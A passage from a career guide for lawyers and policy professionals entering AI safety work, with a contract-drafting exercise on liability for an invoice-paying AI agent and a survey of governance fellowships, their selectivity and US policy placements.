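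### A worked exercise: who pays for an AI agent's mistakes

The contract unit in Frazier's template still needs an exercise, and the following one would fit. Two people can do it in an afternoon.

An English distributor buys a software agent that reads invoices and pays suppliers. The seller built the agent on a frontier developer's model. Its standard terms include this clause:

> The Seller accepts no liability for the acts or omissions of the Agent. The Customer shall review the Agent's actions.

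The distributor receives 2,000 invoices a month and bought the agent so that its staff wouldn't have to review them. Suing the agent isn't an option either. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI systems don't currently count as legal actors. The contract therefore has to put each loss on a company.

The distributor's lawyer might begin with "The Seller shall compensate the Customer for any malfunction of the Agent." The technical partner will object that nobody can tell from the records what counts as a malfunction. For example, an agent that pays a convincing forged invoice may be working exactly as its designers intended. The two then have to question each other.

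| The lawyer asks the technical partner | Answer | Effect on the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Which limits can the seller guarantee? | Payment software can block large sums and unknown accounts. An instruction to the model can fail. | The seller must put these limits in software that the model can't alter. |
| What can still go wrong? | The agent may pay an approved supplier twice, or pay too much. | The clause must cover these errors separately. |
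| How often might that happen? | The seller's test found no errors in 300 invoices, which doesn't rule out a rate of 1 percent. | The cap on compensation must allow for that rate. |
| How will we find the cause? | We need the model version, its instructions, the documents it read and every action it took. | The seller must keep these records and hand them over. |

| The technical partner asks the lawyer | Answer | Effect on the system |
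|---|---|---|
| What exactly do we have to prove? | That the agent paid more than the distributor owed, or broke a fixed limit. | The log must link each payment to an order. |
| How long do we need the logs? | In England a party normally has six years to sue for breach of contract. | Deleting logs after 90 days would destroy the evidence. |
| Can we store everything? | No. Invoices may contain personal data and trade secrets. | The log needs access controls and a deletion date. |
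| Which mistakes matter most? | Money that the distributor can't recover from the supplier. | Testers should concentrate on those cases. |

The test result affects the possible losses most. If the agent mishandled 1 percent of invoices, it would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of handling 300 test invoices without an error (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that rate it would make 20 wrong payments a month. With a limit of £5,000 per payment, the distributor could lose up to £100,000 a month, so a compensation cap of £50,000 a year could run out in two weeks.

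A second draft could read as follows:

1. A "Payment Error" is a payment above £5,000, a payment to an account that the Customer has not approved, or a payment that exceeds what the Customer owes on an approved order.
2. The Seller shall enforce the £5,000 limit and the list of approved accounts through controls that the model cannot alter.
3. The Seller shall record the model version, instructions, input documents and actions behind each payment, keep the record securely for seven years, and supply a copy within five working days of a request.
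4. The Seller shall repeat the agreed tests before it changes the model, and send the Customer the results.
5. The Seller shall repay each Payment Error that the Customer reports within 30 days of discovering it, up to £300,000 a year, unless the record shows that the Customer caused the error. A Seller that cannot produce the record may not rely on this exception.

The seller will probably say that £300,000 is too much. The technical partner can then suggest a trade. If the agent made no errors in 3,000 test invoices, the same calculation would give a rate of 0.1 percent and a maximum loss of about £10,000 a month, so the distributor could accept a lower cap. The estimate assumes that the test invoices resemble real ones and that errors occur independently. A fraudster who finds a trick that works will use it repeatedly, so the parties should also agree on a daily total.

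The pair can finish with the Law-a-thon's third challenge. Suppose the seller pays for an error and tries to recover the money from the frontier developer, which runs the invoice through its original model 50 times without a mistake. If an error occurs in 1 percent of runs, 50 runs will miss it about 61 percent of the time. The seller's lawyer should ask for more runs on the same version of the model, and for the documents on the model's limits that the developer owes the seller under Article 53 of the AI Act. If the developer warned of this kind of error in those documents, the seller has a weaker claim.

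Students interested in liability may soon have more material like this. *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs* describes a team that has been developing a modular course on who should be responsible when AI fails in high-stakes sectors.

### The case for training practitioners

The distributor's lawyer in this exercise would probably never apply for an AI safety fellowship. In 2026 the head of legal at EquiStamp, a company that evaluates AI for safety, argued that the field neglects such people. When a new law takes effect, lawyers, privacy staff and compliance officers inside companies decide how to respond. They know little about AI safety, and if they don't care about the law's purpose, they will tend to comply only with its wording. The few lawyers who understand the technology usually go into policy research or help to write laws and standards.

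The author had seen a similar division at law school. Many students already worked on live cases, but when they answered from experience, teachers told them the exam required something else. A practising barrister once stood in for a lecturer and taught from his own cases, and the school reprimanded him because none of it would be in the exam.

The argument's main example is the data protection officer, whom the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, requires many organisations to appoint. The law requires officers to be independent and report to top management. Yet in 2023, European regulators studied more than 17,000 responses about the post and found officers with too few resources, too little expertise, conflicts of interest or no line to senior managers. In one industry survey, more than half of the organisations designing AI governance were building it on their privacy programmes. So the same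 staff are often becoming responsible for AI while facing the same problems.

A commenter who wrote as a data protection officer corrected the author's description of the officer as a gatekeeper. Under the GDPR, officers advise the organisation and monitor its compliance, but they can't veto a decision, and managers often ignore them. The author agreed that the role worked this way in practice but maintained that lawmakers had hoped for more.

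The correction lowers expectations for training, because better-informed officers would give better advice but would still lack resources and authority. The commenter put more of the blame on regulators and courts, and the author's own figures support that view. When a privacy group reviewed more than 800 of its complaints, about 86 percent were still undecided. Ireland's regulator had collected only about €20 million of roughly €4 billion in fines over six years, though this probably exaggerates how weak enforcement is, because companies can delay payment by appealing. Training company lawyers in AI safety makes most sense where someone outside the company will check the result, as the annual auditor will in Illinois.

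With support from EquiStamp, the bootcamp organiser ML4Good is preparing a first European Seminar on Frontier AI and Law for in-house lawyers, privacy teams and compliance officers. It plans to explain AI safety through concepts they already use. In *What lawyers can do for AI safety*, Radzaj (2026), the barrister whose introduction for lawyers appears above, also wants to bring the profession into the field, and argues that researchers would gain from explaining their work to outsiders.

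The most serious objection came from a critic who replied that if very powerful AI arrives soon, the conduct of a few companies will matter far more than compliance at thousands of others. The author answered that lawyers who advise banks, telecoms firms and other large customers could steer them towards safer products, and so move money away from careless developers. The critic thought this might work over a longer period but was unreliable in a short one. The critic is probably right about this, because a bank's lawyer may never influence how a developer trains its next model. The objection applies less to training lawyers who work at developers, regulators and audit firms, so a seminar with few places could give them priority.

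The critic also warned that experienced professionals often apply their old methods to AI safety before they understand how it differs. A course that starts from familiar legal concepts runs this risk. For example, a privacy lawyer might treat a dangerous capability like a data breach and write a procedure for reporting it afterwards, when the developer needed to prevent it. Teachers can guard against this by using cases in which the familiar answer fails. Researchers can make similar mistakes, since one who has never seen a company evade a rule may write one that is easy to evade.

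The last dispute was about whether the field should help people who sue AI companies, such as the parents of Adam Raine, who blame OpenAI's chatbot for their son's suicide. The author thought it should. The critic feared that lawsuits would make developers concentrate on legal protection instead of on keeping more powerful models safe, and that they might damage relations between safety researchers and the companies. Another participant replied that the same reasoning would rule out suing almost any company. The critic disagreed, saying that safe development of very powerful AI is unusually hard to reduce to standards and that courts have little experience of it. The author added that the existing cases had already helped policy groups explain to officials why rules were needed.

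Neither side offered evidence of how a lawsuit had changed a developer's safety work. But the critic accepted that recent incidents had made lawyers look more useful, mainly because of discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side can demand documents from the other. A litigator can only ask for the right documents if they know what a developer is likely to have, such as the full results of an evaluation or the logs of an agent's actions.

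## Research fellowships and how they select

Research fellowships pay newcomers to work on one question, usually for ten to twelve weeks, while an expert mentor checks their work. A lawyer doesn't get this experience from a course or a weekend event. The mentor comments on drafts, introduces the fellow to people in the field, and can later tell an employer what the fellow is like to work with. Far more people apply than get in.

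### Ten weeks at LawAI

LawAI, which also runs the Summer Institute described above, mainly takes fellows with legal training. In 2026, fellows worked full-time for ten weeks and earned $1,500 to $2,400 a week, according to LawAI's *2026 Summer Research Fellowship* (2026). Each joined one of three tracks: US law and policy, EU law, or Legal Frontiers, which covers newer questions such as how to build AI systems that obey the law.

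Fellows don't need to arrive with a finished plan. According to LawAI's *Summer Research Fellowship (EU Law)* for the 2027 round, the fellow and mentor either choose an existing project or design one that suits the fellow's experience and the team's priorities. The result may be a report or a law review article. Some fellows instead do legal research for several staff projects, and may help advise officials or companies. Fellows also attend team meetings, occasionally present their progress, and comment on each other's work. LawAI sometimes extends a fellowship by up to five weeks, which anyone writing a law review article will probably need.

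Prakriti Bandhan, a lawyer who qualified in India and took a master's degree at Cambridge, was a winter fellow with LawAI's EU team. According to ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows*, she analysed the definition of risk in Article 3(2) of the AI Act, which combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. That definition is hard to apply when the harm has never happened, because nobody has figures on how often it occurs. Bandhan then moved to ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge, to study how a provider should decide which systemic risks are acceptable under the EU's Code of Practice. Her first project prepared her for the second, because a provider has to know what counts as a risk before it can set a limit on risk.

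In 2027 the EU track pays £1,000 a week, plus £7,000 for fellows who move to Cambridge for the whole period. The American track pays $2,000 a week, plus $10,000 for moving to Washington, according to LawAI's *Seasonal Fellowships*. LawAI rarely considers people without formal legal training for either track. But its *Summer Research Fellowship (Legal Frontiers)* invites exceptional applicants from fields such as economics, history and psychology, if they can explain how their research would improve law or policy for advanced AI. Most successful applicants still have a strong legal background.

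LawAI gives conflicting guidance to lawyers from outside the EU. In its general advice, it asks applicants to the EU track to have studied or worked in EU law, but on the track's own page it welcomes people who studied elsewhere and calls EU experience desirable but not essential. Bandhan's fellowship suggests that the track's page is closer to how LawAI selects in practice, but it's worth emailing LawAI before applying.

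### Three months at GovAI

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) accepts people from a wider range of fields and lets them choose their own topic. Its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* pays £12,000 for twelve weeks in London. Fellows spend the first two weeks exploring the field before settling on a proposal with a supervisor. They can write a report, a journal article, an opinion piece or a blog post, and research managers help them decide which would be most useful. GovAI also organises weekly seminars, question sessions with experts, and meetings where fellows criticise each other's unfinished work.

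GovAI doesn't prescribe the remaining ten weeks, but a typical project might go like this. A former financial auditor wants to know how the independent auditors required in Illinois could check a developer's safety claims without relying on its word. She spends the first two weeks reading and asking staff which parts of the question others have already answered. In week 3 she writes a two-page proposal, and her supervisor asks who would use the result. She decides to write for the state agency that will receive the audits, and narrows the project to which documents an auditor should demand.

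From week 4 to week 7 she compares audits in finance and aviation and interviews people who have done them. In week 8 she presents a rough version, and a fellow with a technical background points out that the developer could choose which test logs to hand over. She adds a section on random sampling and spends weeks 9 and 10 on a full draft. In the last two weeks she makes corrections and writes a short summary for officials. The work may be published later, after her pay has ended.

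GovAI's 2026 cohorts included 36 winter fellows in the UK (*UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up*, 2026) and 16 summer fellows in DC (*DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up*, 2026). Calvin Duff, a winter fellow, had spent a decade in the British Foreign Office and had learned Cantonese and written Chinese for a post in Hong Kong. He studied how people in Chinese online media discuss Western essays on transformative AI (IAPS, *2026 AI Policy Fellows*), a project few technical researchers could have done.

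GovAI also has a track for people who don't want to do research. According to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*, fellows work on projects proposed by GovAI or its partners, which in summer 2026 included the UK's AI Security Institute and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Past fellows have run a series of events, designed training for policymakers and written memos on policies that officials were still developing. This work may suit a civil servant or campaigner better than writing a research paper.

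### Who gets in without technical training

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, runs one of the most open fellowships. *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* requires no technical expertise or policy experience, but applicants must know the AI topics that IAPS works on. According to their published biographies, about half of the 28 fellows in 2026 had no technical degree or technical job. They included a law student, a retired army officer who taught philosophy, and a former UNESCO official.

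ERA's only formal requirement is a minimum age of 18, according to its *About the Fellowship*. It divides fellows into technical safety, governance, and technical governance, which uses methods such as hardware checks to help enforce rules. One of its governance fellows in summer 2026, Darryl Slabe, a lawyer with experience of criminal prosecution, studied corporate criminal liability for dangerous AI. Another, Anastasia Gnatenko, who had worked for Google and Ukraine's foreign ministry, designed a system for reporting AI incidents in British public services.

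MATS, a larger fellowship best known for technical research, is harder to judge. MATS's *Policy and Governance* lists technical aptitude, research potential and relevant operational experience as alternatives, so applicants don't need technical aptitude. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* also encourages policy professionals who write well to apply. But few people who apply in policy receive an offer (see the figures below).

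At Pivotal, a strong match with a particular mentor can often count for more than an applicant's overall background, according to *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)*. It therefore makes sense for a lawyer to check the list of mentors first and apply only if at least one of them needs legal or policy work.

Anthropic's fellowship is unsuitable for most people trained in law or policy. *Anthropic Opens AI Safety Fellows Program With $15K Monthly Compute* (Almeida, 2026) describes four months of experimental research on models, in areas such as security and interpretability. *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, an unofficial summary, lists Python programming skills among the requirements.

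| Programme | Recent terms | Without technical training |
|---|---|---|
| LawAI | 10 weeks; £1,000 or about $2,000 a week | Yes, but most places require legal training |
| GovAI | 12 weeks; £12,000 in London, $21,000 in Washington | Yes, for research or applied work |
| IAPS | 12 weeks; $18,000, or $24,000 for senior fellows | Yes |
| ERA | 10 weeks; £10,000 | Yes, mainly in governance |
| MATS | About 10 weeks, with a possible extension | Possible, but with few offers in policy |
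| Pivotal | Check the current round | Depends on the mentors |
| Anthropic | Four months; $3,850 a week | No |

### How selective the fellowships are

The most widely useful figures come from Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, but they vary in quality.

| Zurek's figure | Basis |
|---|---|
| 15–20 fellowships for governance and policy | Her own count, which is approximate because some programmes offer governance only in certain rounds |
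| Mid-hundreds of graduates a year from those fellowships | Her best guess |
| Acceptance rates below 3 percent at many AI safety fellowships | Her unpublished research, which she cites when discussing technical programmes |
| A few governance fellowships with unfilled places | The same unpublished research |

Zurek said her data would appear soon, but she doesn't seem to have published them. Her guess about graduates is plausible. The two GovAI cohorts above had 52 fellows in total, IAPS had 28, and ERA had 17 in governance and technical governance in a single summer. The 3 percent figure is less certain for lawyers, because she didn't give a separate rate for governance programmes.

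The unfilled places are surprising when so many people apply. Zurek suggests that programmes had trouble finding applicants who met the basic requirements. Good applicants may instead have got through but found no mentor who wanted their particular subject. Better preparation would help with the first problem, and more mentors with the second.

For summer 2026, 2,203 people applied to MATS and 126 (5.7 percent) received offers, according to its *How many applicants made it to each stage?* MATS first used a language model to remove applicants who clearly fell short of a minimum standard. It then used language models to score the remaining applications, and mentors reviewed those that scored best.

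Of the 445 people who chose the policy and strategy track, 201 reached the mentors, 30 made it onto a mentor's ranked list and 17 (3.8 percent) received offers, compared with 6.4 percent for the main technical track. The real rate for policy work may be lower, because applicants could choose several tracks and MATS counted an offer under each one they had chosen. Some of the 17 offers may therefore have been for technical projects. In the technical governance track, 20 of the 373 people who applied received offers, but that count may also include offers for projects in other tracks.

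The biggest drop for policy applicants came at the mentors' review, where 15 percent of them reached a ranked list, compared with 23 percent on the main technical track. The figures don't show why, but there may have been fewer policy mentors, or the mentors may have thought less of the applications.

MATS has become much more selective over time. It accepted about a third of applicants in summer 2022, when it first opened applications to everyone, and 4.3 percent in summer 2025. Rates may have settled since then, as programmes have grown along with demand. Pivotal, for instance, went from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. It estimates its own acceptance rate at roughly 3.5 percent, according to *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*

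### What ten applications are worth

Suppose someone applies to ten fellowships, with an independent 3 percent chance of an offer from each. The chance that all ten reject them is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74 percent, which leaves a 26 percent chance of at least one offer. They would need to apply to 23 fellowships to have an even chance.

This is too optimistic for most applicants, because nearly all fellowships want clear writing, good judgement and some knowledge of the field. An applicant who impresses one panel is therefore more likely to impress the next, and a weakness that leads to one rejection will often lead to others. At least five of the 28 IAPS fellows in 2026 had already held fellowships elsewhere in AI safety, including MATS, GovAI and LawAI.

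Suppose the strongest tenth of applicants have a 20 percent chance of getting into each programme, and everyone else has a 1.1 percent chance. The average chance is still 3 percent.

| Applicant | Chance at each fellowship | Chance of at least one offer from ten |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone has the same chance | 3% | 26% |
| Strongest tenth | 20% | 89% |
| Everyone else | 1.1% | 11% |
| Average of the two groups | 3% | 18% |

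The two groups are invented, but real differences between applicants would have the same effect. Nine people in ten would have an 11 percent chance of an offer from ten applications, instead of 26 percent. Becoming a stronger applicant would help them more than sending extra applications. If someone raised their chance at each fellowship from 1.1 to 5 percent, for example by finishing the memo described earlier, ten applications would give them a 40 percent chance.

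Pivotal argues that low acceptance rates put too many people off applying, because a particular applicant's chance may be well above the average. It suggests multiplying the value of a place by the chance of getting one, then weighing the result against the time the application takes. This is reasonable advice, although some applicants' chances will be below average, and programmes benefit from having many applicants. One reader objected that keen applicants already apply to as many programmes as they have energy for, so an extra application takes time from another application rather than from leisure. The reply was that applicants can account for this by valuing their time more highly.

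The time needed to apply varies a great deal. LawAI's form and two interviews for the EU track take about an hour and a half in total, not counting preparation. ERA's first set of essay questions takes about two hours. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) is a technical applicant's account of spending 22 hours on a single application to MATS: four on the general form, thirteen on applications to particular mentors, two on a coding test and three on a work test. The applicant did not get an offer, but found that much of the general form could be reused for other fellowships.

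A lawyer with 30 hours to spare should probably start with LawAI, ERA and GovAI, which pays candidates for its work test. LawAI requires legal training, which rules out most potential applicants, so a lawyer's chance there may be better than at a programme open to everyone.

### Do the programmes favour researchers?

The 2025 online discussion about technical depth, described earlier, began with a complaint from someone who had completed Non-Trivial, a selective fellowship for people who haven't yet started university. They had expected to move on to the next stage fairly easily, but spent six months applying to fellowships without success. They then spent about 30 hours researching how people enter the field, and concluded that entry programmes select for research ability even though organisations most need other skills.

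The complainant counted more than 20 full-time fellowships, of which only three were for people who didn't want to do research. None of the three accepted more than 2 percent of applicants, which made them even harder to enter than research fellowships, at under 5 percent. The argument then had three steps:

- Research fellowships filter out people whose main strength lies elsewhere. Someone better than 94 percent of people at research might narrowly miss a place, although they were better than 99 percent at advocacy.
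- Newcomers see many research fellowships and conclude that research is the only way in. Thousands apply to them each year, while very few write directly to organisations to offer other kinds of help.
- A fellowship also persuades employers that someone cares about AI safety. A researcher gains this evidence in the normal course of a career, but a manager from a technology company has to find another way to provide it.

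The complainant expressed medium confidence in the overall case and in the last two steps, and medium to low confidence in the first. That caution was justified, because the percentages in the first step are illustrative and nobody has tested whether rejected applicants would have made better advocates than those who were accepted.

The manager who had preferred to promote a researcher thought the field was already working hard to train people in government and policy, but lacked leadership training, mostly because nobody knew how to do it well. The manager also doubted that employers cared much about proof of commitment, having hired four people who showed less of it than either hypothetical candidate. But the manager conceded that a familiar fellowship helps, since a reviewer who didn't understand what made these four stand out might have passed over two or three of them. The complainant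 said this reply had changed their mind.

Another participant said that young researchers more usually take an introductory course, apply to the competitive fellowships, do a part-time unpaid project such as those offered by SPAR or AI Safety Camp, and then apply again. This participant agreed that people who don't want to be researchers shouldn't have to follow this path, and suggested part-time projects for them too. Someone else objected that SPAR was no longer easy to get into.

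The complaint applies less to lawyers and policy specialists than the count suggests, because "research" here includes research on governance. Zurek's 15 to 20 governance fellowships mostly teach people to analyse laws and policies and write about them, which is what many lawyers hope to do. The complaint is strongest for generalists, whose main skill is running, coordinating or communicating work.

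### The shortage of generalists

Zurek counted at least three EA Forum posts from mid-April 2026 that described how hard it was to hire generalists. One of them announced the Generator Residency, a new programme from Kairos, which supports student groups, and Constellation, a research centre in California. Its organisers had spoken to about 30 senior leaders in the previous six months. They reported that a research job typically attracted dozens of qualified applicants, while a job outside research might attract hundreds of applicants but only zero to five who met the core requirements. They estimated that about seven fellowships for non-researchers would produce around 300 fellows in 2026, compared with 2,000 to 2,500 from research fellowships.

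The organisers had a programme to promote, and their evidence came from organisations they already knew. But a separate study, based on seven interviews and one written reply from people who run AI safety organisations and teams, broadly supported their view. The interviewers found no clear series of steps that a generalist could follow to enter the field. One interviewee, from a small research organisation, no longer saw a problem after recently filling an operations post through a personal recommendation.

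The Generator Residency planned to take 15 to 30 people for about eleven weeks in summer 2026. Residents spend the first few weeks refining ideas, then carry out a project with a budget and a mentor. The organisers suggested projects such as running a specialist conference or designing a short fellowship for people who communicate AI safety to the public. Residents therefore finish with work they can show an employer, much as a researcher can show a paper.

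ML4Good started its governance bootcamp in response to the same concern. IAPS, like GovAI, has an applied track, which is for people with experience in government, operations, events or grantmaking. In *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*, MATS announced a new track for founders, fieldbuilders and generalists who want to start AI safety projects. GovAI also offers people who are ready to start an organisation a year of support and $150,000 from partner funders.

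These programmes may not solve the most serious part of the problem, which is a shortage of experienced people. The Generator Residency is aimed mainly at ambitious junior people, but the interviewees said the field already had plenty of those. They had much more difficulty finding people with years of experience in management, public institutions or communications. Three months at Constellation can't give a recent graduate that experience, though they can teach an experienced manager about AI safety.

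A participant in the 2025 discussion proposed hiring junior operations staff centrally and placing them in several organisations. The participant also warned that a mistake in payroll or a contract can do real damage, whereas weak research usually wastes only a mentor's time. A programme could reduce that risk by starting people on events or recruitment and having an experienced person check their work.

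### People with jobs and people without visas

Most fellowships expect people to work full-time for about three months. A British solicitor on £80,000 a year would give up about £18,500 in salary over twelve weeks and receive £12,000 from GovAI. The lost pay may matter less than the risk that the firm won't keep the job open.

Some programmes allow part-time work in certain cases. GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* may allow it for congressional staff, think-tank researchers and other Washington professionals whose jobs involve AI governance. In London, GovAI sometimes changes the arrangements for senior candidates with exceptional records. IAPS accepts a small number of part-time fellows and pays senior fellows a third more than the others. Ten of its 28 fellows in 2026 were senior, and several, including a British official and a Texas professor, listed current jobs in their biographies.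 Some people can therefore combine a fellowship with a career, but they are mostly people with impressive careers already. A mid-level lawyer at a provincial firm has fewer options, and may do better with a part-time project and an outside mentor.

Applicants also face obstacles because of where they live. A reader of Zurek's review wrote that most fellowships and jobs are in the US and Europe, particularly the UK, and that the few open worldwide are for technical people. The official rules are less restrictive than this suggests. GovAI's London fellowship can sponsor visas, ERA gives visa support, and LawAI's EU track offers remote work if a visa application fails. ERA's summer 2026 fellows included people from universities in Iran and Hong Kong.

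Washington is harder to reach from abroad. GovAI's fellowship there requires the right to work in the US. IAPS hires remote fellows in many countries, but they must spend the first two weeks in Washington, and its only help with visas is an invitation letter. Applicants from countries whose citizens often wait months for an American visa should ask about this before spending days on the written task.

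The subject of the work can be an obstacle too. Most successful applicants to LawAI's Legal Frontiers track know American, EU or British law well. An expert on Kenyan or Brazilian law may have to do more to explain why a question about that law matters than they would in Nairobi or São Paulo.

Regional programmes can help with this. ILINA, in Kenya, supports African researchers who want to work on risks from advanced AI, and Talos prepares people for policy work in Europe. But regional programmes aren't necessarily easier for non-technical people. Sydney AI Safety expects even governance fellows to understand gradient descent (the method by which software adjusts a model's parameters) and the difference between training and test data. It may make an exception for applicants who convince the organisers they will learn the basics before the programme starts. The earlier account of how models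 are trained covers some of this material, so a lawyer could prepare in a week or two.

### What a strong application shows

GovAI judges research applicants on the quality of their work, relevant expertise, judgement and team fit. It describes judgement as the ability to choose between research directions and to tell which are feasible. Many applicants probably neglect judgement because they concentrate on proving their interest in AI.

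A lawyer who wants to "explore how governments should regulate AI agents" could write a more specific proposal. She could ask whether the AI Act's exemption for testing covers an agent that escapes from its test environment, compare the two main readings, and write a ten-page memo for officials at the AI Office. If the Office published its own guidance first, she would study how providers should report escapes instead. This proposal has an intended reader, a manageable size and a plan for what could go wrong, and a mentor can easily see whether the project fits their work.

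A strong application also explains why the applicant is suited to the question. A prosecutor could point to cases in which a company withheld evidence, and a diplomat could point to a treaty whose inspectors had too little access. Either example is more convincing than a list of AI courses. But IAPS also requires applicants to show that they know the subjects it works on, so reading two or three of its recent papers would help.

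LawAI asks applicants in a recorded interview how they expect AI to develop and what that would mean for society and the law. Applicants need a considered view, but can say what they are unsure about. GovAI's process includes a 20-minute test of abstract reasoning, where legal experience is little help, followed by a paid work test and an interview. GovAI and ERA both contact references late in the process, so applicants should warn their referees early, especially a current employer who doesn't know they plan to leave.

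### After a rejection

A single rejection is weak evidence of someone's ability. Zurek points out that even the best assessment methods predict job performance only moderately well. Large programmes also have very little time for each application. LawAI doesn't give individual feedback, so applicants often have to work out for themselves what went wrong.

*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a 2026 comparison of rejection letters from more than 20 organisations, divides rejected applicants into four groups: near misses, people who need more training, people who applied to the wrong kind of programme, and people unlikely to succeed even with training. Most letters told everyone to apply again, and almost half recommended BlueDot, which many rejected applicants had already tried. ML4Good did better, with seven versions of its letter for different situations, and suggested,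 for example, that overqualified applicants apply to teach.

The stage at which someone was rejected is the best available clue to how strong their application was. At MATS, a policy applicant who reached a ranked list but received no offer had done better than about 93 percent of those who chose that track. They should apply to similar programmes immediately and mention how far they got. ERA interviews roughly the top fifth of applicants, so rejection after an interview is also encouraging. Someone rejected after a work test should, if the rules allow, show their work to a person who does the job and ask where it was weak. Several rejections at the first stage usually mean that the applicant needs a better writing sample or a clearer proposal, or has chosen the wrong programmes.

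The comparison also sorts programmes into a grid by track and by how much preparation they require. Its author filled in the grid with a language model's help and acknowledges that the placements are debatable. One reader objected that it put AI Safety Camp, which is part-time and unpaid, at the same level as ERA, a competitive full-time fellowship. The grid is still useful for finding alternatives that need no one's permission, such as responding to a government consultation or joining a short policy project.

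Applicants have time to improve between attempts. GovAI's deadline for its winter 2027 fellowships was in July 2026, and it planned to send final decisions in October. An applicant rejected in October would have about three months before LawAI's deadline of 29 January 2027. Five hours a week over that period is enough to complete the 60-hour plan described earlier, including a finished memo. Someone who has been rejected three times with the same proposal should change the research question first.

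## Placements and entry into policy jobs

In a placement, a newcomer works alongside the permanent staff of a government office, legislature or policy organisation. Placements are expensive for the outside bodies that fund them, but their supporters argue that nobody can learn how a public institution works from a reading list. Some of the evidence for this comes from employers.

### What employers say they lack

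In the last quarter of 2025, MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They worked for AI companies, think tanks, nonprofits, safety businesses, grantmakers and government bodies. MATS chose these organisations from its own knowledge of the field. John Teichman conducted all the interviews and wrote them up. He calls his write-up a synthesis of impressions and gives no counts, so readers can't tell how many interviewees held a given view. The interviews were mainly about technical safety, and the governance findings come from fewer interviews.

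For governance jobs, the biggest gap was knowledge of policy combined with direct experience of government. This matches the earlier complaint that technically strong candidates don't understand institutions, such as how Congress differs from the executive branch. Much of what these candidates lacked is learned on the job and hard to pass on in writing, including a sense of when a proposal has a chance and how to get a decision out of a bureaucracy. Interviewees therefore recommended placing trainees in real policy processes, for example at a congressional office or an agency, which they considered far more valuable than a policy project done in isolation. The memo from the 12-week plan can show that its author reasons and writes well, but it can't show how the author copes with sudden changes, such as when an office reverses its position the night before a hearing.

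Hiring depends heavily on who can vouch for the candidate. Organisations have little room for mistakes and look for recruits who need little supervision, because senior people have time to supervise only a few juniors. They most trust their own experience of working with a candidate, or a reference from a colleague whose standards they know. MATS Research found that such evidence outweighed credentials, interviews and even publications. Ordinary academic references carry little weight because "every professor says their students are brilliant". Interviewees suggested that mentors instead fill in a standard evaluation of each fellow's judgement, speed, communication and independence.

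Some employers found three-month projects too short to show who can work independently. Others wanted four-week trials used only for hiring, which they thought would let them screen four to five times as many people. Only about three such trials fit into three months, so to screen that many, employers would also have to take more people at once, which is difficult if supervisors are already scarce. Short trials would still suit people with jobs, who might be able to take four weeks of leave but not twelve.

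These hiring findings fit research organisations best. A ministry usually has to advertise a post and score every applicant against the same criteria, so a colleague's recommendation should count for less there. MATS also benefits if employers rely on fellowships to identify good people, and it hadn't expressly assessed how well its 2024 report on hiring needs had held up when a reader asked. But the finding about references is plausible, and it affects how a newcomer should choose a placement. A supervisor who has managed ten fellows and can compare them will write a more useful reference than a famous director who rarely meets them.

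### Four decisions on one bill

The GAIN AI Act, an American bill on advanced chips, is a good example of what tacit knowledge means in practice. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the best chips, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Suppose that a lawyer on a placement had worked on such a bill from the beginning. A reading course would not have told her what to do at four points:

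1. **What to produce.** Staff often start with almost no instructions. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says in Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* that they come to him knowing only that their boss wants to do something on AI. A course would teach the lawyer to write a paper comparing the options. Banks's office first drafted letters with the office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, about the chipmaker Nvidia's relationship with China. A letter needs no vote, and the response shows who will object. Only someone who knows the office can tell that it wants a letter this week and not a paper next month.

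2. **Whom to ask first.** The bill amended the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The lawyer could look up which committee handles export controls (in the Senate, the Banking Committee) and that Warren was its senior Democrat. No syllabus could tell her whether to show the chairman's staff a draft before the senator introduced it, who should make the call, or what they might want in return. Victoria Houed, whose placement was in the office of the Speaker of the House, told Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026) that she had arrived knowing only what she saw in the news. She learned that leadership posts, committee seats and seniority matter more than good ideas.

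3. **When to move.** Legislators folded the bill into the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. A textbook can explain that tactic in a sentence. The lawyer also has to know when the staff who assemble the defence bill stop taking new text in practice, and how much of her draft to give up for a place in it. A better draft that arrives two weeks late is useless.

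4. **Which objections to accept.** A chip company's engineer says that the priority rule would hold up ordinary sales. Hammond points out that Nvidia has plenty of chip experts and also a clear commercial interest in these rules. The lawyer has to decide which part of the complaint identifies a real drafting error, and whom she can ring for a second opinion before the evening. Then the House and Senate negotiate a single text. The final defence act of December 2025 left the chip provision out, and an office in that position has to judge whether to take a weaker version or try again the next year.

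Some of what the interviewees called a lack of government experience is easier to fix, because anyone can learn in a few evenings which agencies exist and how a committee works. TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources* describes a three-week orientation that covers this material, including floor procedure, committee jurisdiction, memo writing and oversight letters. Applicants should study this material before they apply, because learning it on the job is a poor use of a placement.

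### The main American placements

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit, runs the fellowship that suits the widest range of people. It places fellows in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Past hosts include the Commerce and State Departments, the Senate Commerce Committee and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Horizon doesn't require policy experience, and past fellows include lawyers and historians. Competitive applicants need to know their area of technology, but they can show this through coursework, policy writing or serious self-study.

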